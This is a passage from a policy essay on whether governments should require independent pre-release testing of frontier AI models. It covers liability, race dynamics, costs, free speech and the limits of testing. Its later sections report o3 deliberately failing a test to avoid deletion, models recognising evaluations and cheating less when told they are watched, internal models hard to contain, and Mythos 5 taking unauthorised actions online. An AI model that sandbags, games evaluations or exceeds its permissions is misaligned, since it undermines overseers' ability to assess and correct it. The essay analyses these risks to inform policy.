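4. Competition rewards developers for skipping tests that their rivals skip.
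5. Tests prevent enough harm to justify their cost and the delay.

None of these claims settles who should decide what happens after a bad result, so people with very different views on that can accept all five.

### Acting on a risk nobody has measured

In June, for example, the US government issued a directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 without a common measure for comparing models. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) recounts that another company discovered a jailbreak of the model and alerted officials who had not been involved in earlier safety evaluations. The government issued no similar order against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers about as capable. If both models had taken the same test, officials could have compared them before treating them differently.

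A government can make some useful rules without test results. For example, it can require a developer to protect its model weights from theft without knowing exactly what the model can do.

Developers already test their models, so a government could simply require them to hand over the results. The ARI letter says that lawmakers and the public know far too little about the abilities of frontier models, and this requirement would address some of that. It would be enough if developers could be relied on to run the right tests and report the results honestly. The case for mandatory testing therefore depends heavily on developers' incentives.

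### A one-way door

Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called release "a one-way door" in her speech to the Doha Forum on December 5, 2026. According to Lin (2026) in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*, she asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before releasing them. She also asked them to give defenders priority when a model is good at attacking, and to keep a human at the decision point as AI systems become more autonomous.

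Her description fits open-weight models best. Lin notes that people who have downloaded a model can keep using the old version after its developer issues a fix. Alibaba said in August that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months, or about 115 million times a week. That total covers a family of models and probably includes many automated and repeat downloads. Even so, a researcher who found a dangerous ability a week after a model's publication would be far too late to keep it from spreading.

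Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to test open-weight models before release and a weaker one for hosted models, which their developers can switch off. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its list of ten gaps in Britain's AI rules, which counts the lack of safety evidence before release separately from the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

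### When the damage is bigger than the company

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained why the threat of lawsuits sometimes fails to make companies careful enough. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, and it may pay nothing if victims cannot trace the harm to it. Shavell also saw advantages in liability, because companies usually know more about their own risks than regulators do, and courts need to act only when someone has been hurt.

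In an invented example, a developer can pay at most $20 billion in damages, and its new model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster:

| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm | Expected payment by the company | Share the company expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $1 million | 100% |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $20 million | 100% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $20 million | 20% |
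| $500 billion | $500 million | $20 million | 4% |

Suppose the company could remove the risk by spending $100 million on tests and safeguards. If the disaster would do $500 billion of harm, this would be an excellent use of money, since it would prevent $500 million of expected harm. But the company would save only $20 million in expected damages, or $10 million if victims had only an even chance of proving who was responsible.

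Real companies have other reasons to be careful. Their executives don't want to cause a disaster, and bankruptcy would cost shareholders all their future profits. A leading developer might also be able to pay much more than $20 billion, though losing its customers' trust would wipe out much of its value just when victims were seeking compensation.

Compulsory insurance might help as well. An insurer that covered the full $500 billion would have to charge at least $500 million, and it would probably insist on tests before setting a price. But probably no insurer could promise such a sum.

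In the table, the company expects to pay in full for harms of up to $20 billion, so the limit on its wealth gives no reason to add a compulsory test for those harms. The shortfall matters for rare disasters, which most frontier testing laws are meant to prevent.

### Why a careful company might skip the test

Suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, finish similar models in the same week. A thorough test would cost either of them $10 million. If only one tests, the other releases first and takes $150 million of business from it. But each test also makes a serious accident less likely. An accident would frighten customers away from both companies, so each test is worth $50 million to each of them. The table shows how much each company gains or loses compared with neither of them testing.

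| | Beta tests | Beta skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha tests | Alpha gains $90 million; Beta gains $90 million | Alpha loses $110 million; Beta gains $200 million |
| Alpha skips the test | Alpha gains $200 million; Beta loses $110 million | Neither gains or loses |

Whatever Beta does, Alpha is $110 million better off if it skips the test, and the same is true for Beta. If both follow their own interests, both skip it, though each would have gained $90 million if both had tested. A law that required the test would leave both companies better off.

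The result would be different if banks and hospitals preferred tested models so strongly that passing brought in more than $110 million of extra business. Both developers would then test without a law. Testing seems to have some commercial value. Developers let UK AISI examine their models because they find it useful, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*.

There is also evidence of pressure to weaken safety commitments. ARI, which campaigns for regulation, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around" its own safety commitments over the past two years. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that companies do not always put competition first. But a company can revise its commitments when rivals get ahead, so they are least dependable when competition is closest.

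### Disclosure, testing, approval and licensing

The obligations that a law might place on a developer form a ladder, from the lightest to the heaviest:

| Obligation | What the developer must do | What can happen after a bad result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety policy and a summary of the risks it assessed | The public can object, and the state can fine the company for misleading statements | California's SB 53 |
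| Mandatory testing | Have the model tested before release | Officials can warn and advise, but the developer may still release the model | OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 |
| Approval | Wait until an authority clears the model | The authority can block the release | Sexton's proposal for Third Way |
| Licensing | Hold a permit to build or sell frontier models | The authority can withdraw the permit | Brad Smith's call in 2023 for an agency to oversee licensing |

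The EU's rules fall between mandatory testing and mandatory approval, because a developer can release a model without clearance but the European Commission can order the developer to withdraw it.

Supporters of mandatory testing consider disclosure too weak because it requires a company to publish what it knows but not to find out more. A developer that ran two easy tests can comply as fully as one that ran 200 hard ones, and will probably have less bad news to publish. Smith, Microsoft's president, said on December 8, 2026, that disclosure requirements were not enough and called for compulsory tests, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026).

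Many supporters of mandatory testing leave open whether to add approval or licensing later. To approve models, an authority must decide how safe they need to be, and the EU has not managed to set a numerical threshold for that even for hiring tools. A government that had tested 20 frontier models would be in a much better position to choose one. A testing law can also win votes from legislators who would never let officials block a product.

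American proposals already cover several levels of regulation. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would create a compulsory federal evaluation programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legisletter's *S. 2938* reports that a developer that did not comply would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, or about $55 million a day, the minimum fine would be a small burden. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September 2026 went further. It would have let the federal government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies.

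Opinion polls can show that people want AI regulation without showing that they want mandatory testing before release. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans thought the US "should establish safety guardrails for AI systems" and 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a warning label to a licence, and someone who worries only about chatbots for children could have given the same answer as someone who worries about biological weapons.

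### For some supporters, a test alone is below the minimum

Sexton wants more than mandatory testing before release. Under the Third Way proposal, independent evaluators would have to determine whether a model is safe to release, and a model that failed could not go on sale. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and evaluations would continue after release. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible.

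Sexton says the aim is not to give the government "a standing veto" over models, since the government already has one in practice. The memo does ask for the power to block releases, but an authority that must publish its reasons and reconsider by a fixed date has much less freedom than one that can issue an export directive overnight. The memo is less convincing when it lists cars among the products that the United States vets before sale, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles without the regulator approving each model first.

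ARI also treats testing as only one part of the minimum. Its six conditions for a federal law include tests and red teaming before release, standards set by the government, adequate safeguards for any dangerous capabilities found, and a clear procedure for pausing or prohibiting a release in the worst cases.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identifies a practical weakness in OpenAI's version. If CAISI missed its deadline for evaluating a model, the developer could release it anyway. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up. For example, if CAISI had two teams and each took six weeks to test a model, they could finish about 17 models a year. If developers released 25, about eight would reach the public without a completed test.

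CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton says is too small for systematic testing. Britain's testers also have little funding for the task. Constantin reports Metreweli's figure that UK AISI receives 0.004 percent of global AI spending.

### When a test is worth its price

A test is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds what it costs:

chance of danger × chance of detection × harm avoided > cost of testing + cost of delay

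The numbers in this example are illustrative, but the testing budget is based on Sexton's call for CAISI to have at least $100 million a year. If CAISI spent $100 million on testing 20 models, each test would cost $5 million. If a 30-day delay cost the developer and its customers another $200 million, the total would be $205 million per model.

Suppose also that the model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster if nobody tests it, and that a test has a 50 percent chance of finding the danger in time for the developer to remove it. The expected benefit is then:

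0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $500 million

The test is worth more than twice its cost. With these figures, it breaks even when the chance of disaster is 0.41 percent, or about one in 244. Different assumptions can easily reverse the answer:

| Case | Chance of danger | Chance of detection | Harm avoided | Expected benefit | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1% | 50% | $100 billion | $500 million | $205 million | Yes |
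| Poor test | 1% | 10% | $100 billion | $100 million | $205 million | No |
| Safer model | 0.1% | 50% | $100 billion | $50 million | $205 million | No |
| Safer model, no added delay | 0.1% | 50% | $100 billion | $50 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Very costly delay | 1% | 50% | $100 billion | $500 million | $1.005 billion | No |

Nobody knows whether the chance of disaster from the next frontier model is closer to one in 100 or one in 1,000, and in this example that difference decides whether a test with a 30-day delay is worthwhile. But delay accounts for about 98 percent of the cost in the starting example, so a government can make the case for mandatory testing much stronger by shortening the wait. If testers work while the developer is still adding safeguards, the test is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is higher than one in 10,000.

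In the formula, a danger counts as avoided once the test finds it, but if the law gives no one the power to block a release, the developer could ignore the result. If developers ignored one warning in five, the benefit in the starting example would fall from $500 million to $400 million. Tests can also delay harmless models by mistake. If one model in 20 were wrongly delayed by another three months, the average cost per model would rise by $30 million.

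A law should also be judged only by what it adds to the tests that developers would run anyway. If voluntary testing would find the danger 40 percent of the time and mandatory testing would find it 50 percent of the time, the law adds $100 million of benefit, not $500 million. It would also add less cost, because developers that already test have accepted much of the delay. Most of the gain would come from developers that would otherwise test badly or not at all.

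### Delay and the race with China

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argued in June that "an FDA for AI" could make America lose the AI race to China. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may go on sale. Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

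By that estimate, a 30-day wait would use up a ninth to a sixth of the lead, or less if developers kept building their next models in the meantime. But Sacks was objecting to approval by an agency like the FDA, which can take years, as Sexton acknowledges. A test with a fixed deadline is a much smaller burden.

Official review of a public chatbot in China usually takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk. That is longer than any wait in the main American proposals except the abandoned 90-day draft. The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese review covers services for the public in China and may not delay the release of open weights. An American testing law would bind Chinese developers only if they released their models in the United States, and even then officials could do little about open weights that anyone can download from elsewhere.

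*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* puts more weight on what everyone else would lose. It argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because AI could help with work across the whole economy, from reading medical scans to detecting fraud. This fairly describes the largest cost in the break-even example, but a hospital waiting for a new model would usually still have the previous one, so it would lose only the improvement for those weeks. The loss is largest when the new model can do something important that no earlier model could, and the dangers of such models are also the hardest to predict.

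Delay can even make oversight worse. In an article on the advocacy group Encode's website, Helen Toner of CSET warns that barriers to release would lengthen the time when companies have advanced models that the public and independent experts cannot examine. This is a strong objection to a rule that only makes developers wait, but a weaker one to a rule that has independent experts examine the models during that time. The ARI letter asks for more examination before internal use as well as before public release.

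### Small developers, open models and regulatory capture

Testing requirements could help the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a late launch. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. A $5 million test would cost 0.025 percent of a year's revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 12.5 percent for the start-up described earlier, which has $40 million. Even if the government paid for the test, the start-up would still have to wait, and each month of delay would cost it about $25 million because it spends $300 million a year on research.

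A compute threshold can exempt most small developers, and few university laboratories train models with anywhere near 10^26 operations. A small company that builds a highly capable model would not be exempt, but its model could do as much damage as a large company's. The fairest response is to make the test quick and free rather than exempt the company.

Open-weight developers have a better complaint, because a bad test result is more likely to stop their releases. The developer of a hosted model that does badly may be able to release it anyway with tighter safeguards, but an open-weight developer can't rely on safeguards that users can remove. Stopping a release would be a loss for researchers and small businesses that depend on open models. Under a risk-based system, though, the difference is justified as long as testers measure the danger of each model and don't assume that all open models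 are dangerous.

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that Sacks accused supporters of AI safety rules of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. OpenAI and Microsoft both favour compulsory testing, but one would expect this whether they feared a disaster or wanted to burden smaller rivals, so their support is weak evidence of either motive.

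Capture can also make rules too lenient. A large developer might want an easy test that its model is sure to pass, since a government certificate would reassure customers. It makes sense to worry about both problems and still support testing. A House of Lords committee did so in 2024, warning of "inadvertent regulatory capture" while advocating mandatory safety tests, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*.

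The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects a vetting agency to become politicised as well as captured. It points out that the government has already evaluated models, kept them off the market and let them return without anyone knowing what made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. It sees this as a reason to give officials less power. Sexton makes nearly the same complaint about what happened in June, but wants a law that sets out how officials should use their power.

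Sexton's argument is stronger as long as presidents can block a model with export controls whenever they choose. Refusing to pass a testing law would not take that power away. But the James Madison Institute warns that government chokepoints tend to expand, and a testing law could well become an approval law a few years later. Legislators who want only a test should say in the statute that a bad result does not block a release, and set a date when the requirement ends unless they renew it.

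### Why the British government said no

The day after Metreweli's speech, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for independent testing of frontier models before release. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, and he said that no country could pass such a law on its own. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that officials fear UK AISI could lose its early access to American models. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reported that Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

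This objection is much stronger in Britain than in the United States, where most of the leading Western developers are based. A company could delay its British launch without losing most of its customers. Britain would then have older models and perhaps no early warning of what the new ones could do.

The EU's experience suggests that developers are less likely to leave than Reynolds implied. The AI Act already requires testing, and most large Western developers signed the EU's Code instead of leaving. But the EU has more than six times Britain's population, so it is a harder market to abandon. Britain could reduce the risk by accepting tests that developers had already done for the EU or CAISI, since leaving would then save them very little.

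Relying on voluntary cooperation also has risks. The Commons committee notes that it does not guarantee access to new models before release, so UK AISI could lose its early access even if Parliament does nothing. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That is true of models that companies sell there, but the terms would be much harder to enforce against an open-weight model that a Chinese laboratory had put online for anyone to download.

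Reynolds also defended Britain's reliance on separate regulators for each sector, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). These regulators can judge a triage tool or a lending system well. But a health regulator has no obvious reason to check whether a general-purpose model can hack into a power company, and the energy regulator may hear of the model only after its release.

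### Is a model speech?

In the United States, a testing law could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which requires people to get the government's permission before they express something. If a model or its answers count as speech, a rule that delays or forbids the model's release might be unconstitutional.

Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source, and because AI companies make expressive choices when they select training data and design safeguards, much as an editor chooses what to print. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect narrower protection, probably covering a model's algorithms and the text it generates but not its weights. Even so, they think that restricting the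 release of open models, or the APIs through which other companies' software uses a model, would be an administrative prior restraint.

A prior restraint can be legal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state could require films to go before a censor only if the censor decided quickly and a court could promptly review any ban. A testing law with a short deadline and a quick appeal would be easier to defend than one that set no deadline for the agency.

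An American court would probably also consider what the test measures. A test of whether a model can break into a hardened network concerns what the software does. China's question bank on political topics would be very hard to defend in court, because it tests whether a model gives acceptable answers and so concerns what people may read. A test for help with biological weapons is less clear-cut, because the dangerous output is text.

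Stricter requirements generally carry more constitutional risk, but even disclosure rules can be challenged. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws forcing AI companies to publish information may violate the First Amendment, and describe California as an early test case. A law that required developers to give test results to the government in confidence, without publishing them or waiting for permission, might therefore be safer in court than some disclosure laws. However, the public would have to rely on officials to say whether a model was dangerous.

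## What can pre-release tests miss?

A pre-release test is worth much less if it often misses the danger it is meant to find. In the cost example, a test with a 50 percent chance of finding a danger easily paid for itself, while one with a 10 percent chance did not. Nobody has measured this chance for frontier models, and it may be falling. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which drew on more than 100 experts, concluded that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct", according to *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*.

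### Abilities that testers do not bring out

Testers sometimes fail to bring out a dangerous ability that a model has. Specialists call this under-elicitation, and it lets a model pass a test it should have failed.

Poor tools can make a model seem less capable in a pre-release test than it is. In Anthropic's biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, teams used the model to draw up plans, which graders then scored. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's finding that no plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams also reported "significant operational issues" with the product and its tools, which were not necessarily the model's fault. With better tools, teams using the same model might have scored higher.

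Tests can also miss problems when evaluators have little time or access. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. It ran only a few of its own tests on the model's ability to do AI research, and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes counting each hour of red teaming for more if the tester is independent and has deep access to the model. An hour with the model's full weights might count as 1.0, and an hour with ordinary outside access as 0.2. Leaving independence aside, 400 hours of ordinary access would count as 80, less than 100 hours with full weights. Mehta calls these access values placeholders, but even rough values would stop a developer from presenting many shallow hours as thorough testing.

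A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test. A hidden note stated that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed. The researchers designed the experiment to provoke sandbagging, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary tests.

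Under-elicitation can make a model pass a test it should fail, but not the reverse, so a regulator can act on a fail with more confidence than on a pass. It matters most for open-weight models, because once the weights are published, thousands of people can spend years trying to elicit capabilities the testers missed.

### Models that recognise a test

Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort records of tests from records of real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model, given one record of each kind, rates the test as more test-like. Guessing would score 50 percent. The models scored from 76 to 89 percent, and each leading company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

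A model that can recognise a test may not do so unprompted. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic now looks for signs of this in a model's internal activity. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the figures for three earlier models as 32, 35 and 36 percent.

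The 43 percent figure does not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Cheema complains that the system card says little about either. A small experiment gives some idea of how large the effect could be. The researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with an obvious way to cheat, and then repeated it with an added sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour:

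| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If an agent cheated on 7 percent of such tasks in testing but 34 percent in customers' use, then at 10,000 tasks a day it would cheat 3,400 times a day instead of the 700 that testing predicted. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one unusual task. The added sentence might also have served as a reminder to behave, in which case the experiment measures obedience as well as test recognition.

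Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, a model's reasoning about being tested reduced its covert actions in the 2025 work by OpenAI and Apollo. In 2026, however, Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it read a scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest. A test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that testers should report what a model thinks a test is for, because a single awareness rate combines cases with opposite effects.

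This problem is much worse for some tests than for others. A model that builds a working cyberattack can do so whether or not it recognised the test. But if a model behaves honestly in a test, it may behave differently elsewhere. Testers therefore have more reason to trust a hacking score than a finding that a model does not deceive people.

Testers can make their scenarios more like real work and measure how a model's behaviour changes when it believes nobody is testing it. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests removing descriptions of particular tests from the training data, though the proposal rests mainly on intuition so far. Developers could also compare test results with what a model does in a pilot. If it cheats on 7 percent of test tasks but 30 percent of similar real ones, they know the test understated how often it cheats.

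### Gains between one test and the next

Even after test scores have risen slowly for a year, a sudden gain may come with little warning. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but is "not convinced that this methodology will catch [the day a model does] in advance".

The worry comes from the biology exercise, where Mythos 5.2 was good at reviewing literature and at computation, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. If poor judgement keeps the feasibility scores low, fixing it might make them jump, because the model already has the other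 skills.

Mowshowitz also asks what score would have crossed the threshold. Without a number announced in advance, a company can decide that each modest improvement isn't quite enough.

A regulator can set a warning threshold below the danger level. Suppose experts consider a model dangerous at 80 points on some test, and the largest gain between two releases so far has been 15. If the regulator brought in extra testers once a model scored 65, they would arrive a release before a model reached 80, unless the next gain were larger than any before it. Mehta proposes a similar rule, borrowed from bank regulation, that tightens safety requirements when the whole industry is advancing quickly.

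A test can raise an alarm of this kind only if models can still score higher on it. In August 2026, Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of the risk from automated AI research, partly because its most concrete tests had "saturated", meaning that they could no longer register improvement. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), quotes the passage. If one model solves 97 of 100 tasks and its successor solves 99, the testers can't tell whether the successor is slightly or vastly better. Harder tests would help, but they have to be built before they are needed, and building them can take months.

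### Models at work before release

A release test does not cover the months in which a company's own staff use a model. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November Axios article, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen sources, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. The sources also described debates among staff about whether to reserve future models for internal use or stop training new ones.

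The sources are anonymous, and Mills reports that some insiders consider the problem fixable. But Anthropic's own documents confirm part of the account. In August the company disclosed Model 2, a model somewhat stronger than Mythos 5 that it had no plans to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily to write software and generate training data. An unreleased model was also responsible for one of the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July.

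Internal use reaches far fewer people than a public release, which limits misuse by criminals. But it may increase other risks, because a model inside the company can work on the company's code and on the data that will train its successors. A flaw in an internal model could affect later models even if the public never used it. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) summarises a METR study of agents inside four leading companies, which found that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which AI runs without its developer's permission.

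Pre-release tests can miss problems that occur while a company is using a model internally. Suppose a model finishes training in March, staff start using it that week, and the company tests it in August before a September release. If the model misbehaves in May, the test comes three months too late. If the company never releases the model, a law that applies only at release would never require the test. A strict release test might even encourage companies to keep more models to themselves.

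The obvious remedy is to test earlier. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the company already reviews models before deploying them internally, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements. A law could require a first test before a model gets access to a company's main systems and the full test before release. The first test could be short, since its main purpose would be to decide how tightly to contain the model.

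Early tests need containment too, and government laboratories can have the same kind of accident as companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a UK AISI test in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### Three versions of Fable 5 in two months

A product can also change after it passes. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with deliberately cautious filters, and acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. After the jailbreak reported that month, Anthropic brought the model back with an extra filter against hacking. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* found that the new version scored about 10 points lower on a software engineering benchmark because the filter also caught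 ordinary coding requests. In August, Anthropic loosened the biology filters, which reduced the number of blocks by about 85 percent (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

A test of the June safeguards would be poor evidence about the August ones, even if these changes were all sensible. If the filters had blocked 10,000 biology requests a day, after the change they would block 1,500 and let the other 8,500 through. If one in 1,000 of those 8,500 were dangerous, eight or nine dangerous requests a day would now get past the filters. The real number may be much lower, since Anthropic kept the blocks on virology and toxicology.

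Customers change models as well, by fine-tuning them or connecting them to new tools. A model that can only answer questions about a power station is much less dangerous than the same model with the password to its control system. Mehta tries to capture this with a formula:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. A model trained with 10^26 operations, with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.01, would score 5 × 10^23. If customers connected it to enough systems to raise its reach to 0.2, its score would rise twentyfold, to 10^25, without any change to its weights. Mehta would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed, and would set a minimum reach for very capable models so that nobody treated a sealed one as harmless.

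Multiplying three rough estimates gives a very rough score, so the score is more useful for deciding when to test again than for measuring danger. A rule could require developers to retest after a large change in tools, access or safeguards, and limit the new test to what changed. Requiring a full test for every adjustment to a filter would be worse than having no retesting rule, because developers would be slow to fix faults.

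### Harms that take a crowd to notice

In *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight*, the research institute Data & Society responded to the White House's plan to test frontier models. It welcomed government oversight as long overdue, but argued that protecting people will take more than "a single point of intervention, in a lab environment". It wants attention to the whole chain of development and use. It noted that experts have long called for audits, assessments of AI's wider effects and basic privacy protections, none of which appeared in early reports of the plan.

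A single laboratory test can miss discrimination, for example. Suppose a model shortlists 30 percent of male applicants and 27 percent of equally qualified women. A tester would need about 3,500 applicants of each sex to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A laboratory could invent that many applications, but it could not know how each employer would word its instructions or whether recruiters would correct the model's choices.

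Dependence on a chatbot is even harder to test for. A person might take six months to go from asking friends for advice to asking only the chatbot. A two-week test cannot detect that change, and a pilot would have to last much longer than most do to detect it.

This objection is decisive against making a pre-release test the only rule for AI, but it is a much weaker reason to have no test, because someone seeking help with a biological weapon needs only one good answer, and a laboratory is the safest place to find out whether a model will give it. Slow and widespread harms need other rules, such as those for hiring tools, and studies of how people use AI over time. A government with little money might have to choose between these measures and frontier tests. The severity of the possible harm would then favour the tests only if people expected them to work.

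### When a weak test is worse than none

A weak test finds some problems, but it can do harm if people take a pass as proof of safety and drop other precautions.

Suppose a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and that precautions such as monitoring and limits on access would prevent 60 percent of disasters. Suppose too that developers fix every danger a test finds. The table shows the chance of disaster that remains:

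| | Precautions kept | Precautions dropped |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.40% | 1.00% |
| Test that finds 10% of dangers | 0.36% | 0.90% |
| Test that finds 50% of dangers | 0.20% | 0.50% |
| Test that finds 80% of dangers | 0.08% | 0.20% |

If everyone keeps the precautions, even the weakest test lowers the risk a little. But if people drop them because a model passed, the test that finds half the dangers leaves a higher risk (0.50 percent) than keeping the precautions without a test (0.40 percent). In this example, a test that replaces the precautions has to find more than 60 percent of dangers to reduce the risk further than the precautions alone.

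The risk of false assurance therefore depends on how people describe and use the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 mentions in its summary that external testing by METR produced findings consistent with the company's own assessment. That is accurate, but METR called its work preliminary and based it mainly on information from Anthropic, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. A politician who read only the summary might reasonably think that outsiders had tested the model independently.

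In October METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review "relatively lightweight" and disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Every test certificate should disclose its limits this openly.

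A safeguard can also pass its test and still be switched off where people need it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A laboratory test of the filters would not have revealed this, because the problem was where the company had applied them. Finding it would have required checking the working system.

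In its September system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic was right to revise the rating, but people who had relied on the earlier one could not go back and take more care.

### More tests, wider margins and power to act later

Supporters of mandatory testing mostly accept these limits. They would also test models before internal use, repeat tests after release, and leave a safety margin for what the testers missed.

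Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessor, Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" for its filters and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. A regulator could require wider margins for models that have had less testing. Mehta's proposal does this by putting tighter restrictions, such as less access to tools or a slower release, on a model with few hours of independent red teaming. The developer can then get looser restrictions by letting outsiders examine the model more thoroughly, which is a better incentive than a simple pass mark.

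Extra tests also cost money. Suppose a full test costs $5 million, as in the earlier example, and each model needs one before internal use, another before release and two smaller repeats at $1 million each. That comes to $12 million per model, or $240 million a year for 20 models, which is more than twice the $100 million a year that Sexton wants for CAISI and 16 times its current budget. A regulator with less money would have to reserve the full series for the few most capable models and give the others a short test. It could also save money by using the test before internal use as the first part of the release test.

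Repeat tests are useful only if somebody can act on the results. If a test in March finds nothing and a test in June finds that the model can now attack hospitals, an authority whose powers ended at release can only publish a warning. An authority with continuing powers could order the developer of a hosted model to restore a filter, restrict an ability to vetted customers or suspend the model. Developers cannot recall copies of open-weight models, so the safety margin for those models has to be wide enough before release.

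## Who should run the tests, and who may stop a release?

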